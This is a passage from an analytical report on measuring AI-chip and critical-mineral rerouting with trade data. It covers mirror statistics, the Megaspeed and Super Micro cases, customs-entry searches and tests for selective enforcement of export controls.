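The national figure is too high because it includes legitimate trade. The firm-level figure is probably too low, since one company can import the goods and pass them to a sister company for export. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the provincial measure. Rerouting explains 8.8% of the $52.8 billion growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021 by that measure, and 21.1% by the national one. Value added in Vietnam explains 39.8%.

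The average tariff increase of about 12.5 percentage points raised the rerouted share by 1.74 points, and newly established firms accounted for nearly all of that rise. *Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026) also finds both transshipment and real processing in Vietnamese firm-to-firm records, on different timelines. Firms also bought more parts inside Vietnam, but a substantial share of these additional purchases contained Chinese inputs, so even local purchases do not clearly distinguish Vietnamese production from Chinese.

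The national estimates also depend on how detailed the product codes are, and were 1.5 to 2.5 times as large with four-digit codes as with eight-digit ones. An analyst who matches all trade under heading 8471 could similarly mistake a Malaysian firm for a rerouter if it imports AI servers for its own use and exports ordinary computers.

For AI chips, however, the Vietnamese method could also underestimate rerouting. A firm evading US tariffs has to declare its goods to American customs as Vietnamese, which puts the second leg on record, but a chip smuggler does not have to declare the second leg to Malaysian customs at all. With Malaysia's own figures, the method could find at most $0.6 billion of server rerouting to China in 2024–25, because Malaysia recorded only that much trade. It would miss any rerouting in the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz identified.

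### Chinese minerals through Thailand and Mexico

American buyers have also used third countries to get around Chinese controls. China banned exports of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States on 3 December 2024. The United States then imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico by the end of April 2025, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years, according to the Reuters report *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

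China's antimony exports to Thailand and Mexico also grew. The two countries were among its three largest markets in early 2025, though neither had been in the top ten in 2023. Local production is unlikely to explain the antimony they export, because neither country mines much and each has one smelter. The Mexican smelter reopened only in April.

Commercial shipping records show that Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tons of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas firm that had previously imported most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun itself. The records don't show where the raw material came from, so they don't prove that Thai Unipet broke Chinese law. Two executives at US companies separately told Reuters that they had obtained restricted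 minerals from China.

The case is easy to see in trade data partly because US law does not forbid the purchases. The importers, like Chinese buyers of H100s, had little reason to hide these purchases from their own customs service.

Gallium is harder to follow. The head of one American company told Reuters that he received about 200 kilograms of it a month from China, relabelled as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent through another Asian country. A shipment that small would not noticeably change a country's iron or zinc trade. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* also notes that small volumes make illicit gallium harder to detect.

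China suspended the ban in November 2025, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. The suspension allows the same test in reverse. If the Thai and Mexican antimony was mostly Chinese, those shipments should have fallen once Chinese exporters could again get permission to sell directly. A genuine new supplier would probably have kept some of its American customers.

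### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* (2025). The exports began rising sharply in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its chip controls.

The 366% figure is not a before-and-after comparison, because the stricter controls were already in force in March 2024. A rough difference-in-differences is possible with the figures that Tom's Hardware gives for computers (heading 8471) and computer parts (heading 8473):

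| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $3.4 million | $402 million | $1,874 million |
| Computer parts | $27 million | $15 million | $61 million |

Between March 2024 and March 2025, trade in computers grew by a factor of 4.7 and trade in parts by a factor of 4.1, so the growth factor for computers was only about 15% larger. With March 2023 as the starting point, it was about 245 times as large. Neither ratio is a good estimate of rerouting, because single months are noisy and parts are a poor placebo, since the parts heading includes boards that carry AI chips. Laptops would be a better placebo, but the published figures combine them with servers.

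Even the size of the surge is uncertain. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the March total at $2.40 billion and the annual increase at 1,390%. Both outlets cite Taiwan's trade administration, so the discrepancy may come from different product codes or data revisions. TrendForce reports a record $2.74 billion for April 2025 and $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. It calls all of these imports GPUs (the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI) but warns that the customs headings include other hardware.

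Even with better data, the main difficulty would be telling smuggling from renting. A sudden increase in servers going to Malaysia after the controls could mean that dealers were smuggling them through the country, or that Chinese companies had started to rent computing power there, which was generally lawful until November 2026. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. Both explanations predict that shipments to Malaysia would rise at the same time, and by more than shipments to countries that serve few Chinese customers. Difference-in-differences on the first leg can show that the controls caused more servers to go to Malaysia, but not whether the servers stayed there.

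The AI Diffusion Rule, due to apply from 15 May 2025, gave buyers another reason to hurry. Some of the March and April imports may have been purchases that companies would otherwise have made later.

The second leg suggests that data centres explain most of the surge. TrendForce puts Malaysia's imports from Taiwan at $11.3 billion for 2024 and the first four months of 2025. Juniewicz's entire $3.2 billion gap for 2024–25 would be 28% of that, and a smaller share once the rest of 2025 is included. The comparison is rough because the gap leaves out some smuggled servers. But smugglers would have had to move far more through Malaysia than the mirror data suggest for diversion to account for most of the imports. Counting the servers in Malaysian data centres would be a more direct check.

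TrendForce's series ends in April 2025, and the figures for 2026 cover each country's trade with the whole world. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports rose by 44.2% in the first eight months of 2026, to $574.3 billion, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of them. That is about $24 billion of machines a month. Malaysia's record of $2.74 billion would be about 11% of that monthly figure, so even a much higher Malaysian figure in 2026 could reflect the worldwide boom.

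DIGITIMES's *AI需求帶動大馬出口創新高 9月年增54.5%* (2026) reports that Malaysia's exports in September 2026 were 54.5% higher than a year earlier because of demand for AI products. An increase in its electronics exports to China could therefore come from Malaysian factories rather than rerouting, and an analyst would have to compare that increase with Malaysia's exports to other countries.

There is more direct evidence that at least some servers went on to China. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, said on 30 November 2026 that the serial numbers of servers with banned chips reportedly in Shanghai matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). These servers would look the same in Taiwan's export statistics as ones running in Johor. A week later, *Taiwan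 says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Taiwan and the United States were investigating shipments to China through third countries, and that Taiwan was considering wider export controls.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 provides a new control date, because shipments to Malaysia now require a licence unless the buyer has an American parent. If smugglers were important customers, Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia should fall, and its exports to countries outside the new licence requirement may rise. But the rule also restricts remote access for Chinese companies from the same day, so a fall in exports could mean either that smugglers had left or that data centres had lost their Chinese tenants.

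### Why Nvidia's sales to Singapore were mostly not shipments to Singapore

Concern about rerouting has also focused on Singapore because of how much revenue Nvidia's accounts attribute to customers billed there. Fortune reported in 2025 that the share was about 18%. Nvidia and Singapore's government both say that shipments to Singapore generated only about 1–2% of revenue.

Companies often buy equipment through an office in one country and use it in another. Suppose a cloud company's Singapore office pays for Nvidia hardware that is shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Texas. Nvidia's accounts show revenue from Singapore, while Taiwan's customs office records an export to the United States. Singapore's customs office records nothing, because the hardware never entered the country.

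Customers paid about $18 of every $100 of Nvidia's revenue through Singapore, but at most $2 of that was for goods shipped there. Comparing the revenue with Singapore's imports would therefore show a gap of at least $16, although a difference between billing and delivery addresses would be enough to explain it. The goods behind that gap could have gone to any country, including a restricted one, and TrendForce notes that Nvidia does not have to disclose where its chips physically go.

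Some servers that did reach Singapore may have been diverted. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. Investigators believed that the servers might contain banned Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, and they suspected that the final users were in China. If so, the servers went from Singapore to China through Malaysia, and comparing Singapore's exports to China with China's imports from Singapore would not have detected them.

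## Shipment records and chips that cannot be located

Even if smuggling explains Malaysia's missing server exports, the national totals don't show which companies were trading. Individual customs entries name the sender and the receiver, so investigators can identify companies to question. They can also add up everything one company imported and check how much of it they can find.

### Searching customs entries for a chip's name

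Commercial customs databases cover only countries whose governments release or sell their customs entries. The published findings on AI chips rely mainly on records from Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Indonesia. Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China publish totals but generally do not release entries with company names. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says detailed smuggling data is difficult to collect under existing laws.

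But import entries usually name the foreign supplier, so Vietnamese records show some of what Taiwanese companies ship to Vietnam. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

The most useful part of an entry is the goods description, a line of free text that the trader or freight agent writes. It may name the chip even though the HS code does not. Investigators search it for chip names, manufacturers' part numbers and the models of server that hold AI chips, and then sort the results. Here are some invented entries:

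| Description | Quantity | Value | Price per item | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU NVIDIA H100 80GB | 8 | $240,000 | $30,000 | AI chips |
| Heat sink for H100 module | 200 | $9,000 | $45 | An accessory, so a false match |
| Rack server with accessories | 4 | $1.5 million | $375,000 | Perhaps AI servers, but a search for chip names misses them |

A price filter would catch the rack servers, but it would also bring in expensive database machines that contain no AI chips.

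The open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s this way, worth $642,060 in total and bound for two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam had sent a buyer in Hong Kong eight A100s in one shipment and sixteen in another.

Investigators next try to find out who owns or controls the companies. They look up each company's name and address in a corporate register and trace its shareholders and directors upwards until they reach a person, a government or a country that keeps its register closed. All Eyes on Wagner linked Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese company, ETRON Global. Matching on names alone is risky, since a Taiwanese designer of memory chips is also called Etron. A shared registration number, address or director is much better evidence.

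Ownership matters because the US licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Chinese ownership is easy to miss, even in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. A company can also be controlled by someone who owns no shares in it. Grunewald cites a report that Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

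Shipment records can expose trade that leaves no mirror gap. In 2024 Bloomberg used customs data to report that Dell servers with Nvidia chips had gone from India to Russia. India has not joined the Western controls on Russia, so neither the seller nor the buyer had much reason to lie to customs. If both declared the servers correctly, only the individual shipment records would show what the goods were.

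### Fifty shipments worth $13.4 million

C4ADS (2026) searched more widely and, in a report published that September, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, less than the price of one AI server. At $25,000 a chip, they would contain about 540 chips.

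C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and it says the result almost certainly understates the true volume. Counting this way keeps false matches low, but it selects for exporters who described their goods truthfully. Dealers in Malaysia had less to fear from naming the chip before July 2025, when the country began to require a permit for these exports. Those without a permit now have a reason to describe the chips as something else. If a similar search of 2026 records found fewer Malaysian shipments, exporters might simply have changed their descriptions.

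A customs entry also cannot prove that a shipment was illegal. It does not normally show whether the exporter had a US licence, and a faulty card going back for repair may have the same description as a new one for sale. C4ADS calls the shipments diverted, which is probably right for most of them, because US officials denied licences for the most powerful chips by default during those years.

C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 to see who ends up with restricted chips. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million. Many were small items in large orders. In one contract, a state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform, and C4ADS used ownership records to trace the supplier to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate.

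These contracts are good evidence that Chinese institutions can get restricted chips, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. American rules allowed sales of A100s to China until October 2022, so the four in that contract may have been old or second-hand stock. C4ADS also cites a tender from Shanghai Maritime University that had not yet led to a contract, which shows that the university wanted the chips but not that it received them.

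### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

A material balance does not depend on finding the shipment that left. It starts with the chips that came in:

chips unaccounted for = chips that entered − chips found − chips known to have left legally

A positive result may include chips that have broken or are in a warehouse that nobody checked, so it is not a count of smuggled chips. Even if the result is zero, Chinese companies may still be using the chips, because the owner may be renting them out.

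The best-known example is Megaspeed, which rents out Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Crypto News Navigator, in a summary of the findings, attributes the figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and, as Grunewald describes it, found about 86,000 chips:

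136,000 − 86,000 − 0 = 50,000

That is 37% of the imports. The zero is an assumption, since neither company has published a figure for chips that left legally.

Small errors in the import count have a large effect on the number of chips unaccounted for. If Megaspeed had moved 5% of the 136,000 chips from Malaysia to Indonesia, and both customs offices had recorded them as imports, the total would be 6,800 too high. Correcting the double count would reduce the number unaccounted for by 14%, to 43,200.

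Timing could matter even more. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025 alone, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia finished counting before they arrived, they would explain about a third of the 50,000.

It is also unclear what the 50,000 represents. Grunewald describes them as chips that Nvidia looked for and couldn't find. Stanciuc writes that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found this count to be 50,000 too low. If Stanciuc's version is right, Nvidia may have found every chip on its list while another 50,000 were never on it. That would fit Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything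 where it should be.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware. Based on those visits, it later said, without a count, that it had located "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

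Chips in storage could plausibly explain at least part of the gap. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that Americans who visited a technology park in Malaysia found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in their boxes.

It is also unclear how Megaspeed got the GB300s, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but $787 million worth of a new model is a lot for spares. The chips could have come from a server maker or distributor that already had them in stock. The import records don't show whether Nvidia knew about the shipments.

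Nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company categorically denies it. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory. The inventory will be more convincing if it lists serial numbers that Nvidia can match to its sales records, because a total alone could include chips that Megaspeed borrowed or bought later.

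The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation that the Commerce Department began in 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reports that prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia for information about this case and the Super Micro case.

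Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations in connection with server purchases. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police can read the Singaporean declarations, but they need foreign records to find out whether the servers then went somewhere else.

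The police therefore asked the United States and the destination countries for information. The ministry says that Super Micro, which supplied servers relevant to the case, gave only limited cooperation. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence in connection with the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

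### More servers than Thailand could easily power

When nobody has counted the chips, electricity can provide a rough check on where they could be running. The Super Micro case is the clearest example. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against a co-founder of the company and two other men over servers allegedly diverted to China. Prosecutors say the scheme brought Super Micro about $2.5 billion in sales through a Southeast Asian middleman, called Company-1 in the indictment. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm.

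Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At $400,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 eight-chip servers. A server with B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment might add 30%:

6,250 × 14 kW × 1.3 ≈ 114 MW

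With H100 servers, which draw about 10 kilowatts each, OBON would have needed about 81 megawatts. If Thailand has 300 megawatts, OBON would have needed between 27% and 38% of the national total, much of which other companies must already be using.

So the servers were probably not all running in Thailand. If OBON had access to 40 megawatts, it could have run at most about 35% of the B200 servers, and the rest would have been idle or in another country. The calculation doesn't show which. Some servers may have been waiting for a new building, as Megaspeed's boxes in Malaysia may have been, or OBON may have legally sold some to a buyer elsewhere. Bloomberg applied a similar check to Megaspeed and found that its imports were inconsistent with its declared data centre capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

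The alleged Super Micro shipments should have left US investigators more evidence than most. The servers were assembled in the United States, according to the Justice Department, and then went to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE (2026). The exporter would therefore have had to file Electronic Export Information for the shipment to Taiwan, and BIS can compare the destination in those filings with where the servers later went.

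Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repackaged the servers before they went on to China. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty, Quartz (2026) reports. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources describe Alibaba as one of several end customers, but Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reporters could not reach OBON. The allegation that the servers went to China appears in an indictment, while the account of OBON's role comes from anonymous sources.

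### Why shipment records find so little

C4ADS's total is tiny beside the other evidence:

| Evidence | Value | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS's 50 shipments, 2023–25 | $13.4 million | Exports to Hong Kong and China whose records name a restricted chip |
| Megaspeed's 50,000 chips | About $1.7 billion, at its average import price | Chips missing from Nvidia's count in late 2025, most or all of which Nvidia says it has since identified |
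| Super Micro case | $2.5 billion | Alleged sales through a middleman |
| Malaysia–China server gap, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | Chinese imports with no matching Malaysian export |

The $13.4 million that C4ADS found is about 0.5% of the Super Micro figure and 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. These percentages don't measure the share of smuggling that C4ADS detected, because the figures cover different shipments. A server that a Malaysian exporter truthfully declares as bound for China is part of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded, so it cannot be part of the gap. C4ADS and mirror statistics each detect a kind of shipment that the other misses.

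A small total from shipment records is compatible with a very large trade. Suppose dealers divert $2 billion worth of chips. If 30% of that goes through countries whose records are on sale, exporters declare 10% of those shipments, and 20% of the declarations name the chip, a perfect search finds:

$2 billion × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = $12 million

But if each of the three shares were 50%, the same $12 million would imply a true total of only $96 million. Nobody knows the shares, so scaling up C4ADS's figure would be guesswork. Support for a total in the billions has to come from the other evidence, including criminal investigations. Evertiq reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars.

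Because some countries don't publish shipment records, the apparent routes also skew toward countries that do. C4ADS's findings feature Vietnam, India and Malaysia partly because investigators can get records there. A dealer who ships straight from Taiwan to Hong Kong does not appear in any of those three countries' records. Vague or false descriptions hide more shipments, and larger dealers probably disguise theirs best, since they have more to lose. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists relabelled goods and seemingly legitimate companies among the features of recent prosecutions.

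Duplicate entries, by contrast, inflate the total. One shipment can appear in two vendors' databases, and chips that travel from India through Vietnam to Hong Kong can appear in both India's and Vietnam's export records. Investigators can remove many duplicates by comparing dates, weights, values and company names, but two identical orders on the same day will look like one.

The hardest bias to correct is that investigators look where they already have suspicions. Megaspeed was in the news before C4ADS examined its owners, and it is one of the two companies that dominate Epoch AI's table of cases. Once a company is famous, reporters search for its directors, suppliers and landlords, and they learn far more about it than about an obscure dealer. Three reports on Megaspeed may all rely on the same customs entries and audit, so they should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

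For customs entries, fixing the search terms in advance and applying them to every importer in the database is a partial remedy. A material balance needs a comparison with companies that nobody suspects. Megaspeed's 37% is alarming if ordinary data centre operators fail to locate only 2% of their chips on a first count, but much less so if they typically fail to locate 30%. Nvidia may already have some of the data for this comparison. Fortune (2025) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell in 2024 to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

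## Selective enforcement: what it is and how trade data could show it

Governments and outside investigators tend to find smugglers where they look for them. If officials catch many chip smugglers in one country and few in another, the second country may have fewer smugglers, or officials may not be looking as hard there.

Selective enforcement means applying a rule more strictly to some countries or firms than to others whose conduct is similar. It is covert discrimination if the government intends it but does not acknowledge it. Suppose dealers in two countries divert the same share of the AI chips they buy, but the exporting government punishes only the dealers in one of them. This is covert discrimination if ministers secretly told officials to spare the other country because it is an ally. If it happened because the government has an export control officer in only one of the two countries,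 the government is still enforcing the rule selectively, but unintentionally.

### Practices that are easily confused with it

| Practice | Example | Why it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discriminatory rule | A regulation requires a licence for Malaysia but not for Japan | The unequal treatment is in the published text |
| Unequal licensing | Officials refuse most applications for one country and few for another | The applications may differ in the chips or the buyers |
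| Risk-based inspection | Customs opens more crates from firms with past violations | The firms' conduct differs |
| An agency too small to act everywhere | Officials can investigate one tip in twenty | Similar violators have the same small chance of punishment everywhere |

Licensing becomes selective enforcement if similar applications get different answers. A small agency also enforces selectively if the tips it drops are always about the same country.

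A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how hard it can be to identify selective enforcement. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that Korean firms used to make chips and screens. It stopped giving bulk licences for sales to Korea but kept them for other countries, which was an openly discriminatory rule. Korea also complained of unnecessary delays and uncertainty, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*. Delays could come from the rule itself, a shortage of staff or officials deliberately working slowly. Korea withdrew the case in 2023, before any ruling.

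### What trade law requires

Article X:3(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, requires governments to administer their trade rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner", which comes close to a ban on selective enforcement. The European Union cited this provision in a January 2022 complaint about measures it attributed to China, according to *GATT 1994*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

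Other articles concern what the rules restrict. Under Article XIII, a government that restricts exports of a product to one WTO member must similarly restrict exports of it to all other countries. Article I:1 requires that any advantage given to exports bound for one country also apply to exports bound for all members, and Article XI:1 bans most export restrictions other than taxes.

China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against the American chip controls in December 2022. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, lists its claims, which include violations of Articles I:1, X:1, X:3 and XI:1 but not XIII. Most of the complaint is about rules that openly single out China, but two claims are about how the United States administers the rules. China alleges that the United States does not administer them uniformly and impartially, and that it told certain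 chip companies to apply for licences before publishing the requirement. Jaffe does not assess these two claims because they depend so heavily on the facts, some of which enforcement data could supply.

The United States replied that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" at the WTO. It relies on Article XXI, which allows a government to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action falls into one of a few categories. These include measures on trade that supplies a military and measures taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

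For decades, almost no ruling tested the exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for some destinations and not others. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without deciding whether the licensing broke Article I. A WTO panel first ruled on the exception's scope in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. It held that governments can largely judge their own security interests, but that panels can decide whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to security. In 2022, panels rejected the American claim of an emergency in cases about metal tariffs and the labelling of goods from Hong Kong.

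Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to argue that chips supply the Chinese military, a ground that no panel has interpreted. He considers the overall case surprisingly close.

The most relevant ruling on selective enforcement came in 2020 under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has the same security exception. Saudi Arabia had refused to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster that pirated a Qatari network's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused measures that kept Qataris from defending their rights in Saudi courts. But it did not excuse the refusal to prosecute, because it saw no plausible connection between that refusal and Saudi security. By the same reasoning, a government might successfully defend its chip controls as vital to security but still struggle to justify ignoring smugglers in a friendly country.

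China had not taken DS615 to a panel as of April 2026. Even a ruling in its favour might have no legal force, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeal court, which has had no judges since 2020. The United States appealed a January 2026 panel report on its clean energy tax credits, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026). The GATT is therefore more useful for defining fair treatment than for enforcing it.

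### Tariff evasion by a president's family

The most detailed evidence that customs data can reveal favouritism comes from studies of import taxes. After a revolution overthrew President Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011, the authorities confiscated companies that he and his relatives owned. Rijkers, Baghdadi and Raballand, in *Political Connections and Tariff Evasion*, used a list of these companies to identify 206 importers connected to the family. They then compared the exports to Tunisia that other countries recorded with the imports that Tunisia recorded, for 1,386 products in 2002–09.

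They define the log gap as exports minus imports, so a positive number means missing imports. It differed sharply according to who imported most of a product:

| Main importers of the product | Average gap, tariff of 36% or more | Average gap, lower tariff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ali family firms | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| Other private firms serving the home market | 0.09 | −0.14 | 0.23 |

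A gap of 0.80 means that for a typical product the exporting countries recorded about 2.2 times as much trade as Tunisia did. High tariffs widened the gap for both groups, but about four times as much for the family's products. The pattern also held in regressions that controlled for permanent differences among products and among supplier countries.

The family's firms seem to have evaded tariffs mainly by declaring low prices. They declared prices 8% below the average for the same product from the same country when the goods were highly taxed, but normal prices when the goods were lightly taxed.

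A third comparison is between trade before and after the revolution. If the family had used its power to evade tariffs, the gaps should have shrunk after 2011, especially for its highly taxed products. The price gap for these products did shrink, but their quantity gap grew, and the gap in total value did not change significantly. Informal trade with Libya and Algeria was growing at the time, so some goods may have stopped going through customs. Rijkers and colleagues also had no company records after 2009 and had to assume that the family's firms had kept their old share of each product.

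The study shows that connected firms evaded more, but it is less clear that customs let them. Officials said in interviews that colleagues were less likely to report fraud by the family's firms, partly because they feared retaliation. They also said the firms knew the inspection criteria and kept adapting to them. Either behavior could produce the gaps. Knowing what share of each firm's shipments officers inspected would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but customs would not disclose it.

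### Favoured inspectors in Madagascar's main port

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, did get internal records of this kind, from Madagascar's main port, Toamasina. The port's computer system is supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, apart from giving more of them to faster workers. A customs broker, who files declarations for importers, should therefore not be able to choose an inspector. For each pair of broker and inspector, Chalendard and colleagues calculated:

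excess share = inspector's share of that broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

If an inspector handles 6% of all customs declarations but 25% of one broker's, the excess share is 19 percentage points. Researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times to see how large an excess could arise by chance. About 10% of the declarations they studied came from inspector-broker pairs that met too often for chance to be a likely explanation.

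Frequent meetings could still have an innocent explanation, so Chalendard and colleagues next examined how inspectors treated these declarations. The goods had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices than others, so honest inspectors should have found more fraud. Instead, after adjusting for such differences, a 10-point increase in the excess share was associated with 20% faster clearance and a 2.8-point lower chance that the inspector recorded fraud, compared with an average chance of 8%. They estimate that without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher.

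In November 2017, after seeing early results, the head of customs had an outside company, GasyNet, assign declarations to inspectors. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared. They came back about four months later because computer staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet. Among the declarations GasyNet assigned at random, inspectors who happened to be paired with a broker often were no more lenient with that broker, which is strong evidence that the earlier pairings were corrupt.

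The study works because the port's rules define impartial treatment as a random draw. Researchers studying chip controls from published trade data have no random draw to compare with and do not know which officer handled a shipment. Instead, they usually compare how the same rule affects two countries.

### A triple difference

Suppose a government starts requiring a licence to send AI servers to either of two countries, one it is friendly with (the favoured partner) and one it is not (the disfavoured partner). The rule is the same for both, and dealers in both had diverted chips at similar rates. If officials enforce the rule evenly, it should reduce trade in restricted goods with both countries by about the same proportion, after allowing for changes in trade in similar unrestricted goods.

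The figures below are invented:

| Exports to | Goods | Before the rule | After the rule | After / before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured partner | Restricted | $200 million | $80 million | 0.40 |
| Disfavoured partner | Similar, unrestricted | $100 million | $80 million | 0.80 |
| Favoured partner | Restricted | $300 million | $300 million | 1.00 |
| Favoured partner | Similar, unrestricted | $200 million | $250 million | 1.25 |

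The calculation has three steps:

1. For the disfavoured partner, divide the change in restricted goods by the change in unrestricted goods: 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.
2. Do the same for the favoured partner: 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.80.
3. Divide the disfavoured partner's result by the favoured partner's: 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

If the rule had affected the disfavoured partner as it affected the favoured one, the disfavoured partner would have received $200 million × 0.80 × 0.80 = $128 million in restricted trade. It received $80 million, which is 37.5% less. Comparing restricted goods alone would have put the shortfall at 60%, because that method would count a general decline in trade with the disfavoured partner as an effect of the rule.

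In logarithms the same result is:

(ln 0.40 − ln 0.80) − (ln 1.00 − ln 1.25) = −0.47

With data on many countries, products and months, a researcher would estimate it as β in a regression like the one Chupilkin and colleagues ran on exports to Russia's neighbours, but with the disfavoured partner as the destination.

A β of −0.47 means little until we know how often chance alone would produce a value that low. To estimate this, the researcher can rerun the regression with false start dates, and with other countries that face the same rule treated as the disfavoured one. If a third of these placebo runs give −0.47 or lower, the original result could easily be due to chance. This check is especially important for AI hardware because only a few product codes are available and trade in servers is volatile.

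Analysts can apply the same test to mirror gaps. Suppose dealers in both partner countries resell servers to a forbidden buyer in a third country. If officials overlook the dealers in the favoured partner, more undeclared servers may leave it, which would widen the gap between the third country's imports and the favoured partner's exports. In another invented example, the log gap for restricted goods (importer minus exporter) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for the favoured partner and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the disfavoured one. For unrestricted goods, it rises by 0.1 in both. The triple difference is (0.2 − 0.1) − (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.6, which would fit leniency towards the favoured partner.

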